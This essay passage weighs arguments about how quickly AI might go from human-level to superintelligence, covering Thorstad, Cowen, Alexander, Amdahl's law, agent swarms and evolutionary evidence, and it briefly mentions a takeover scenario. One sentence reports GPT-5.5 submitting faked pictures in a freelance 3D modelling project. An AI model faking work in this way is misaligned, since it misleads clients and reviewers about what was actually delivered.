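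Kruel also asked a question that is harder to answer: if a chimpanzee's brain ran a million times faster, would it soon reach human intelligence and, if not, why should a human-level mind do any better at reaching the next level? This challenges the claim that faster thinking brings much faster improvement, which the speed reply assumes without proof. One difference is that a human-level AI could do AI research, which a chimpanzee can't do at any speed.

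### Thorstad's burden of proof

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes that an intelligence explosion will carry AI orders of magnitude beyond the average human. His case doesn't depend on ignorance about intelligence. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a sound concept and that AI may come close to the human level.

One of his five reasons is that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. The other four are obstacles to growth:

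- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
- Resources and the laws of physics set limits.
- Exponential growth in computing power has so far brought at best linear gains in performance.

Thorstad thinks these reasons put the burden of proof on defenders of the intelligence explosion hypothesis and that, until they meet it, "it is appropriate to place low credence" in the hypothesis. He doesn't think the reasons make an intelligence explosion impossible.

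He then argued that two leading defenders have not met it. The philosopher David Chalmers had proposed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replied that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the pattern will last through many rounds of improvement. Chalmers's argument also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

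Bostrom, the other defender, suggested that capability doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that AI gets easier to improve as it gets better. But Thorstad pointed out that the research effort needed to keep chips improving grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

These criticisms show that Chalmers and Bostrom did not prove their case. The further conclusion that an explosion is improbable depends on the low starting probability and the four obstacles, and the two overlap. If the starting probability is low because growth usually slows down, it already reflects harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits, which are why growth slows. Someone who lowers the probability for the general pattern and then again for each cause counts much of the evidence twice.

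The hypothesis Thorstad attacks is also more extreme than many current forecasts. As he defines it, growth must keep accelerating through several orders of magnitude, and he cites Chalmers's image of a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. If AI improved very quickly for two years after AGI, became far better than every human expert and then leveled off, that hypothesis would be false, but the takeoff would still have been fast.

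Williams makes a similar case from starting probabilities, which he calls "default scepticism". Crazy things rarely happen, and these forecasts predict the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years. But he thinks a responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly and doesn't assume that human abilities have some mysterious source that machines could never copy. He also says he knows of no knockdown sceptical argument. Sceptics therefore have to allow that the believers might be right, and he thinks this should weigh heavily in collective decisions. So although Williams thinks fast takeoff is improbable, he doesn't conclude that society should assume slow change.

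### The "safe uncertainty" dispute

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued about this last step. They were debating whether AI might wipe out humanity, but much of their reasoning also applies to takeoff speed.

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argued that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. He recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, which means treating every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. He distrusted long arguments for catastrophe because they create an illusion of predictability, and because destruction is easier to imagine than the many ways it might be avoided. He anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane whose chances of landing safely were radically uncertain. He replied that staying on the ground isn't an option, because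 the long period of stability Americans have enjoyed is ending whatever they do about AI.

Alexander responded in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that everything will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He considered three stronger arguments that Cowen might have meant and tested them on the case of a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

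The first was that things very rarely kill humanity, so without strong evidence we should keep the probability very low. Alexander answered that we have no record of alien starships, or of AI above the human level, from which to take a rate, so people can pick whatever record suits them. About a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture have failed to kill everyone, which suggests a rate near zero, but he said that each more intelligent human species has wiped out its predecessor, which suggests one near 100 percent.

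Another candidate gave extinction a 1 percent chance because it is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes. But these outcomes aren't equally likely, and anyone can lower the figure by thinking up more of them. Alexander also considered the rule that a claim without proof has zero probability. He compared this to early statements that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between people. Nobody had yet done the studies, and the virus did spread.

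Alexander's summary leaves out much of Cowen's position. Cowen expected great upheaval but thought the good would considerably outweigh the bad. He supported research on making AI safe and had paid for some of it. He based his case for going ahead on the benefits of cheaper intelligence, competition with China and his belief that stability was ending anyway, so he wasn't simply inferring safety from ignorance. But he also called extinction by AI "a distant possibility", which is a judgment about probability that agnosticism can't justify, so Alexander was right to ask him for a number and a reason.

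Cowen's rule gives different results for takeoff depending on how specific the forecast is. A takeoff that starts in March 2028 and lasts eleven weeks is very unlikely because it is so specific. A forecast of a takeoff lasting less than five years covers a huge number of such scenarios, which could add up to a high probability even if each is remote. Slow takeoff also covers many scenarios, and the rule gives no reason to think their total probability is higher.

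Alexander's own rule, that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50 percent chance, also has a problem. Takeoff could last less than a year, one to ten years, or more than ten years. Only one of these can be true, but at 50 percent each, their probabilities add up to 150 percent. We could give each a third instead, but then the answer would depend on how we divided up the possibilities, which is what Alexander criticised about the list of a hundred outcomes.

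Cowen has since given reasons for expecting a slow takeoff that don't depend on ignorance. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) argues that inefficient sectors, many of them run or subsidised by government, make up a large share of the economy and will be slow to use AI well. In remarks to *The Economist* that appear in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), he added that as AI gets stronger, weaknesses elsewhere, including in energy, regulation and sluggish institutions, hold it back more. People can check these claims about how the economy works, but the claims bear mainly on how fast AI changes the world and much less on how soon AGI leads to superintelligence.

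### A worked example

A simple model shows how ignorance affects a forecast. Let T be the number of years from AGI to superintelligence, and suppose T has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution suits a quantity that can't be negative and might be anywhere from a few weeks to many decades.

Two numbers fix the distribution. The median, m, is the time that T is equally likely to fall below or above. The spread, σ (sigma), represents the forecaster's uncertainty. About two thirds of the probability lies between m divided by e^σ and m multiplied by e^σ, where e is about 2.718. The chance that takeoff lasts less than a year is

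P(T < 1) = Φ(−ln m / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With a median of 10 years, ln m is about 2.303. If σ is 0.5, we need the share of the curve below −4.6, which is about 0.0002 percent. If σ is 1.5, we need the share below −1.54, which is about 6 percent. The table adds a second forecaster, whose median is half a year.

| Median | σ | Middle two thirds | Chance of under 1 year | Chance of over 10 years |
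|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.5 | 6 to 16 years | 0.0002% | 50% |
| 10 years | 1.5 | 2 to 45 years | 6% | 50% |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 4 to 10 months | 92% | 0.0000001% |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 6 weeks to 27 months | 68% | 2% |

Admitting to knowing less means using a larger σ, which moves both forecasters' chances of a takeoff within a year towards 50 percent. The fast forecaster's chance falls from 92 to 68 percent, while the slow forecaster's rises about 30,000-fold from 0.0002 percent. A sceptic can fairly object that 92 percent is too high, but the same ignorance means that 0.0002 percent is far too low.

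Greater uncertainty also separates the most likely time from the median. When the median is 10 years and σ is 0.5, the distribution peaks at about 7.8 years. When σ is 1.5, it peaks at just over one year, although the median is still 10, because the probability of a long takeoff is spread thinly over many decades. Someone with the second distribution could truthfully say both that the most likely time for superintelligence is about a year after AGI and that takeoff will probably last more than five years.

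Readers can easily confuse a forecast's most likely year with its median. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, with Alexander as a co-author, ends in one version with AI killing nearly everyone in 2030. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), a long criticism of such forecasts, the psychologist Steven Pinker notes that 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

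The example leaves out some kinds of ignorance. Under a lognormal distribution, takeoff always finishes eventually, but AI might never reach superintelligence. If we give a 30 percent chance to its never getting there, the 68 percent falls to about 47 and the 6 percent to about 4. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible therefore lowers the probability of fast takeoff, but it lowers the probability of slow takeoff by the same proportion. The example also keeps the median fixed while the spread grows. A forecaster who doesn't understand intelligence may not know where to put the median either, and the choice of median matters more than anything else in the table.

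### What could fix the median

One idea is to start from complete ignorance and treat all possibilities alike, but there are several ways to do this, and they give very different forecasts. Suppose we know only that takeoff will last between 0.1 years, about five weeks, and 100 years. If every length in that range is equally likely, the chance of a takeoff under one year is 0.9 percent. If every tenfold range is equally likely, so that 0.1 to 1 year has the same chance as 1 to 10 and 10 to 100, it is 33 percent. If every average speed is equally likely, where speed is one divided by the length of the takeoff, it is 90 percent. Someone who knows only the range has no reason to prefer one of these forecasts.

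Forecasters therefore usually look for similar cases in the past, which they call a reference class. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson compares AI to general purpose technologies such as steam, electricity and personal computers. These took decades to have a wide impact because firms had to reorganise their work and buy other equipment to benefit from them. In *The Problem*, an introduction to the dangers of AI from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) looked instead at tasks that computers have taken over. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having beaten even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Bensinger and colleagues expect AI with human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence.

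Hanson's reference class concerns how long a technology takes to change the economy, while the Go example concerns how long AI stays near the human level at a task. Both could be right, in which case superintelligence would arrive quickly but take a long time to change the world. Alexander reports that writers on the forum LessWrong call this kind of dispute "reference class tennis" and advise against taking part, which seems too pessimistic here.

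The record of automated tasks is the closer match for the time from AGI to superintelligence, but Go is a favourable case for fast progress. Judging by Felten's ratings, chess programs took decades to improve by a similar amount. A superintelligence also has to be far better than people at nearly every mental task, so the slowest tasks count as much as the fastest. The record therefore supports a wide range of possible times better than a median of a few months.

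A trend in AI itself can supply a median forecast without any theory of intelligence. As Williams recounts, the length of software tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence could handle tasks a thousand times longer than an AGI can. That would take about ten doublings, or nearly six years at the older pace and about three at the newer one. The doubling times are measured, but the factor of a thousand is a guess, and a theory of intelligence would help most in estimating that factor.

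Trends also end. Thorstad's example is world population, which grew so fast in the twentieth century that a model published in 1960 projected an infinite number of people by 2026. There are now a little over eight billion, and growth has slowed. Forecasters who extend an AI trend beyond the human level need a reason to think it will last that long.

*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) argues that sceptics have the same difficulty. Pinker had complained, much as Kelly did, that forecasters of doom treat intelligence as a single quantity, and had added that any intelligent system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later models will be more intelligent still. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling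 argument that it will do so at any particular point, including just below the human level.

This is a good answer to someone who is sure that AI will stop near the human level, but it is little help in predicting speed, because a steady rise past human ability could take two years or forty. If we don't know where progress levels off, it could also level off only a little above the best humans, which would fall short of superintelligence.

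### Which claim is extraordinary?

Thorstad explains in a footnote that by an "extraordinary" claim he means one with a low prior probability, the probability it has before we consider the specific evidence. On this definition, the rule that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence is a consequence of Bayes' theorem, which can be written as

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

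The strength of evidence is how many times more likely we would be to see it if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the evidence for fast takeoff has a strength of 20. A reader who starts at 1 percent (odds of 1 to 99) ends at about 17 percent, while one who starts at 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4) ends at about 83 percent. Both agree about the evidence and reason correctly, but only the second ends up thinking fast takeoff is likely. Saying that the first reader is right because the claim is extraordinary only restates that reader's starting probability.

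Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, disputed that starting point for a related claim. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he accepted the rule about extraordinary claims but argued that AI powerful enough to transform the world within a few decades is a less extraordinary prospect than people tend to think.

How extraordinary fast takeoff seems depends partly on what we assume. Williams compares the whole scenario, including its arrival within a few years, with the rest of human history, and by that standard it is extraordinary. But takeoff starts from AGI, and history has no ordinary case of what happens once AGI exists. It would be strange for AI to become far better than the best humans within two years, but also strange for it to improve rapidly up to the human level and then stay close to it for forty years, since nothing obvious about machines makes that level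 a natural stopping place. Both claims need an argument. A low probability for the whole scenario doesn't show which is more likely, because much of the doubt may be about whether AGI will come soon.

People who can't decide which starting point is right can average the forecasts, weighting each by how likely they think it is to be right. Weighting the two confident forecasters in the table equally gives a 46 percent chance of a takeoff within a year. Giving the slow forecaster nine times as much weight as the other lowers that to 9 percent. Neither figure is well grounded, but treating fast takeoff as negligible would require being almost certain that the slow forecaster is right, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that nobody understands general intelligence.

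Whether it makes sense to assume slow change also depends on what people propose to do. In an interview shared in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) argued that people who fear AI need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over an uncertain risk. It is reasonable to ask for strong evidence before a government bans a line of research. That standard would be far too high for hiring a few dozen people to watch for the first signs of a takeoff, since even a 6 percent chance could justify the expense.

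## How fast a system could act, however capable it is

The speed reply relies on quantities forecasters can measure without a theory of intelligence, such as how fast an AI works, how many copies of it can run and how many hours a week they work. Forecasters can use these to estimate how much work AI could do, but whether that work would bring fast progress depends on what else progress requires.

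### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described three forms that superintelligence could take:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds that together far outperform any mind or organisation that exists today.
- A quality superintelligence works at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees.

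Forecasting quality superintelligence requires some idea of how hard it is to make a mind smarter, which nobody has, according to the doubt argument. Forecasting faster or more numerous AIs doesn't require this, because once a company has one AI of human ability, it can run the program on faster chips, or on more of them, without understanding how it works.

Bostrom imagined a mind that ran 10,000 times faster than a human brain. It could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. But the outside world would seem almost frozen to it. A cup that takes 0.4 seconds to fall from a table would seem to take more than an hour.

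Today's models already write faster than people and run in many copies, so AI wouldn't have to reach human ability to gain these advantages. The first AI as clever as a good researcher could therefore do far more work than one human researcher as soon as it was running.

### How fast AI works now

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, quotes an estimate by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI already works at about ten times human speed. The Navier–Stokes proof provides a rough check. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents, programs that work on a task by themselves, found the proof in 88 hours. They wrote about 130 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Since 88 hours is 316,800 seconds, each agent's average speed was

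130 billion ÷ (10,000 × 316,800) ≈ 41 tokens per second

At three quarters of a word per token, a typical figure for English, that is about 1,850 words a minute. People speak at about 150, so the agents wrote about 12 times as fast as a person talks. This is close to Patel's figure but only a rough guide. OpenAI moved agents onto the problem partway through, so the average number at work was probably below 10,000, and each agent probably wrote faster than this. A model may also need pages of text to reach a step that a good mathematician sees at once.

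The agents also worked without a break. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so working nonstop multiplies output by about 4.2. At ten times human speed, one agent could do about 42 weeks of ordinary work in a week.

Running 10,000 agents for 88 hours gives 880,000 agent-hours. If the agents worked at human speed, they would do as much as one person working full-time, at 2,000 hours a year, for 440 years. If they worked ten times as fast, they would do 4,400 years' worth. One person wouldn't necessarily have needed thousands of years to find the proof, because much of this effort must have gone into approaches that failed.

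OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would then be about $6.5 million, or a little over $7 per agent-hour. That is cheap compared with a mathematician's pay, but money and chips still limit how many copies a company can run.

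### What more copies add

Ten thousand copies of a researcher may not produce ten thousand times as many discoveries. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel can dramatically raise AI's capabilities.

In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) describes an experiment that partly supports him. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories shared a chat workspace and a server for their papers. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics. The agents wrote 936 studies, most of them about small language models, and reviewed each other's work. They reliably found mistakes when they could run the code, but they had few new ideas. Some of their habits were better than those of many human scientists. For example, about a third of the agents in the first laboratory openly corrected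 their own findings before publishing them.

The Navier–Stokes agents found something new, but not only because there were so many of them. They ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI called significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in around 50 hours. OpenAI's staff gave that result to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, passed useful insights between groups, and switched to a better-trained version of the model during the work. Nobody has reported what 1,000 agents, or 10,000 agents with a weaker model, would have achieved.

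Large groups of minds are also nothing new. In *AI will not "launch" again*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) suggests that superintelligence has in a sense been under way for the 10,000 years that people have had writing. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, repeats Naam's example of the chip maker Intel, where teams of people and computers design faster chips and then use them to design the next ones. This feedback has kept computers improving without an abrupt explosion.

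These examples show that a collective can improve itself for decades at a fairly steady pace. But people did part of the thinking in both, and nobody could make them think ten times faster or copy the best of them overnight. If AI took over their part, that limit would disappear, though building factories and making chips would still take time.

### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl explained in 1967 why adding processors speeds up a program less than people might expect. Some steps have to happen one after another, and extra processors don't shorten them. The rule now called Amdahl's law applies to any project that speeds up only in part:

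S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the project's original time spent on the part that speeds up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole project becomes.

A project that needs 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for experiments takes 100 days. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, it takes 0.9 days, but the waiting still takes 10, so the project finishes in 10.9 days, about 9 times faster. If the project had needed 50 days of each, it would finish in 50.5 days, only about twice as fast.

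| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10× faster | Thinking 100× faster | Thinking 1,000× faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 9.9× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 91× | 100× |

The upper limit on the speedup is 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the project's time spent thinking. The project would reach that limit if thinking took no time. When thinking takes up 90 percent of a project, even the millionfold advantage that Good supposed for electronic pulses would make the project less than ten times faster. Beyond a certain point, a forecaster learns more by finding out how much of the work is waiting than by estimating how fast the AI is.

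By the same law, any wait that can't be shortened would slow an intelligence explosion. In the earlier example, rounds of improvement took 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, all within two years. Suppose that two of the first twelve months are waiting that never gets shorter, while the other ten keep halving. The rounds then take 12, 7, 4.5 and 3.25 months, so only three finish within two years, and in the long run a new round finishes about every two months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research group Forethought, makes the general point that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time for each round falls rapidly towards zero.

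Progress in this example is still fast. Twenty rounds finish within five years, whereas only five rounds would finish if each took twelve months. A fixed delay rules out the most extreme kind of explosion but still allows a takeoff that lasts a few years.

### Kelly's objection

Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no mind, however clever, could work out how to cure cancer or stop ageing just by reading all the existing research and thinking about it. Somebody has to do experiments on cells, animals and people, and living things grow and respond at their own pace.

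Physics provides a similar example. Mukunda recalls that Dario Amodei, though optimistic about AI in biology, wrote in 2024 that particle physicists have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them. Mukunda also describes the race to build the first aeroplane, in which Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. His aircraft fell into the Potomac because a design that had worked in small models failed at full size. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel.

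Kelly is right that thought needs evidence. How fast a project can move depends on how much new evidence it needs and how quickly AI could get it. The Wrights used a wind tunnel to replace slow, expensive flights with quick bench tests. AI might similarly shorten the wait for evidence in several ways.

Simulation moves an experiment into a computer. It works when researchers know the governing equations and can solve them well enough. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to design aircraft, for example. Nobody has equations of that quality for a whole human body, so a simulated drug trial can't yet replace a real one.

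Laboratories can also run many experiments at once. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes automated laboratories that work around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, though doubts remain about their reliability. Running day and night provides at most about four times the hours of a 40-hour week, but more equipment could increase the number of experiments much further. Parallel work helps only when the experiments don't depend on each other's results, and it can't shorten a single long experiment, such as a trial that follows patients for five years.

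The most promising way to speed up research may be to choose experiments better. Suppose a laboratory tests ideas one at a time, each test takes nine months, and one idea in ten is right. It will need ten tests on average, or seven and a half years. If AI raises the success rate to one in three, the average falls to 27 months, though each test still takes nine months. Even with perfect choices, the laboratory would have to run one test, so this method could make the search at most ten times faster.

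OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* describes an October 2026 project in which the company worked with PerturbAI and Scripps Research to search data from millions of brain cells for experiments worth doing next. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reports that the project used 1,946 agents. If the analysis used to take three months and the laboratory tests take nine, cutting the analysis to 32 minutes would shorten the whole project only from twelve months to about nine. The larger gain would come from better leads, but nobody can measure that gain until laboratories have tested them.

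AI research also needs experiments, but most of them run on computers, so the supply of computing power limits them more than biology does.

### A famous proof and ordinary freelance work

The Navier–Stokes problem was close to ideal for a fast system because no step, from launching the first agent to verifying the proof, had to wait for a laboratory, a customer or a regulator. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that this check gave mathematicians confidence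 in the result.

The 88 hours don't include some earlier human work. Willison recounts that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent almost a year on related problems, with a lot of help from AI, before a breakthrough in August. OpenAI started after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and such rumours are a clue to where an effort might succeed. OpenAI said its researchers and agents hadn't seen the pair's work, but that it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

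The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how well AI does paid freelance work. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), describes the method. The index contains 240 real projects from the freelance site Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took professionals 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

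The best AI passed 2.5 percent of projects when the index appeared and 16.1 percent in July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. That is a huge improvement in about a year, but the best AI still failed most projects two months after AI had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found a similar gap on their own organisation's work, which includes graphic design and planning research. The best models scored 65 percent on average. They also note that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores, partly because benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade.

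A likely explanation for these results is that a computer can check a proof. Task length doesn't explain them, since the freelance projects took people hours and people had failed to solve Navier–Stokes for decades. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and attempts succeed or fail independently. With 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995 percent, and an automatic checker can pick it out. Without a checker, somebody has to read through the 10,000 attempts to find the roughly ten good ones. Thousands of copies are therefore much more useful where checking takes little effort.

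Freelance work has no such checker. 新智元 reports that when the index's developers tried using AI as the judge, it gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape.

Easy checking also helps in training, because developers can let a model practise thousands of times and reward only correct answers. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research has this advantage too. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models better, which it can test. In the later *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) admits that a model able to solve Millennium Prize problems still can't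 be his video editor. He thinks that doesn't matter much, because an AI that is good only at AI research could help build more general ones.

The researcher Cindy Wu objected that most of the difficulty is in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel replied that good measures exist, including how well a model predicts unfamiliar text and how quickly it masters a new video game. These would help, but the faked pictures show how easily a measure can mislead when the work is hard to inspect. AI research seems to fall between proving theorems and freelance design, probably closer to proving theorems.

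### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption sets the pace of AI's effects. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" didn't mean unimportant. They distinguished between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Like Hanson, they expected that last process to take decades. Factories needed about 40 years to rearrange their buildings and jobs around electric motors. They expected adoption to be even slower where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine.

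Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole job can go. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks the newest models come close to matching most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but he points out that most jobs also involve many other tasks. If computer work takes 40 percent of someone's week and AI does all of it instantly, the person can get through only about 1.7 times as much work. Care is an extreme case, since Bryson notes that looking after one disabled person can take all of a carer's time, and that such work will never scale.

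Adopting AI may also add work for people, at least for a while. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

This argument is weaker if a fast AI can do some of the reorganising itself. New firms could build their work around AI from the start, and an AI that can use existing software wouldn't need new buildings. But these firms would still need customers, permits and trust, and a faster AI wouldn't make courts or safety regulators decide more quickly.

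The bigger problem with using this argument against forecasts of fast takeoff is that an AI company can use its newest model in its own research the day training ends. It doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt the model, though it may need their money to buy more chips. Slow adoption, like Cowen's point about inefficient sectors, is therefore weak evidence about how soon superintelligence will follow AGI.

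### Great change without an explosion

Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he sees is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an intelligence explosion. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion to have.

Even if an intelligence explosion is unlikely, the world could still change very quickly. If AI made technology advance five times faster and the pace never rose again, changes that would have taken a century would arrive in twenty years. Falling prices could have a large effect too. If the cost of an agent-hour halves every year, the same budget buys 32 times as many agent-hours after five years, even if the agents never become smarter. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a century of progress in a few years, and even that requires only AI that can substitute for human researchers,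 which doesn't have to be smarter than they are.

The speed reply removes one supposed limit, but it doesn't show that change will be fast. Its defenders also need evidence that most of the work between AGI and superintelligence is thinking, or that AI can greatly shorten the rest of that work.

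## What evolution and the history of technology suggest

No AI has yet gone from human level to far beyond it, so nobody has direct evidence of how long that takes. But both brains and machines have become much more capable in the past. People who study these cases hope to learn how hard further gains are without having to explain what intelligence is.

### The evolution of the human brain

The evolution of the human brain counts against the idea that every further gain in intelligence takes exponentially more computing power, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Fairly modest changes led to a species that has walked on the Moon. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, not a hundred times. Natural selection took roughly five million years to get from *Australopithecus*,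 an early relative of ours, to modern humans, and it didn't need ten times as long for each improvement as for the one before.

Yudkowsky found more evidence in the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking were of little use, later generations should evolve smaller brains and use the saved energy for something else, such as the immune system. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better thinking must have been worth the extra energy for much of that time.

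Yudkowsky then considered a mind that directed its own improvement. Natural selection acted on our ancestors from outside, and it didn't get better at improving them as they became cleverer. But an AI that improved itself would also get better at making improvements. He therefore expected any such AI either to stall, because it couldn't yet make improvements that mattered, or to improve faster and faster, with few cases in between.

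The fossil record is better evidence that large gains are possible than that they would come quickly. Yudkowsky acknowledges that it provides hardly any numbers. Childbirth limits head size, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. Selection for intelligence also probably grew stronger over time, which could hide diminishing returns. Our own history may make intelligence look easier to produce than it is, because there is nobody to consider the question on planets where it never evolved. A step that was easy for evolution may also be hard for engineers, or the other way round.

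### Hanson's reply: culture

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints fifteen of Robin Hanson's objections to the idea that one AI project could suddenly overtake the world. In several that concern evolution, Hanson argues that human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, and that humans pulled ahead mainly through culture, by sharing what they learned. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson added that language and culture seem to have come from several small improvements to the brain. Evidence of an important difference in architecture could change his mind.

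The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes a similar case in *The Secret of Our Success*. Small children do no better than chimpanzees on many tests of reasoning, but they are much better at learning from others.

Hanson suggests that sharing culture has a threshold, and a simple example shows how that could work. Suppose each generation makes one discovery and passes on a fixed share, s, of everything it knows. The stock of knowledge then approaches 1/(1 − s) discoveries, which is 2 if half survives each time and 100 if 99 percent does. A society that passes on 99 percent therefore ends up knowing fifty times as much as one that passes on half, even though its members are no more intelligent.

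The timing of human progress supports the cultural explanation. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. Cities, science and spacecraft all came within the last 12,000 years or so, with no comparable change in the brain. If culture explains most of the gap in ability between people and chimpanzees, that gap is much weaker evidence of what a better brain can do.

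Yudkowsky anticipated this reply. He thought individual brains must matter too, because chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. He also doubted that people already get nearly all the possible benefit from sharing knowledge. We still pass it on through slow speech and years of schooling, while an AI could copy a skill exactly. In the example, raising the share of knowledge that survives from 99 to 99.9 percent would multiply the total stock by ten again.

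AI has already had part of the gain from culture, because language models learn from text that people took thousands of years to write. It can't get that gain twice, but it could still gain from better sharing between copies, which needs no new theory, and from better algorithms. The evolutionary record doesn't show how hard those algorithms will be to find.

### Chollet's case against an explosion

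François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, extended the argument from culture in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

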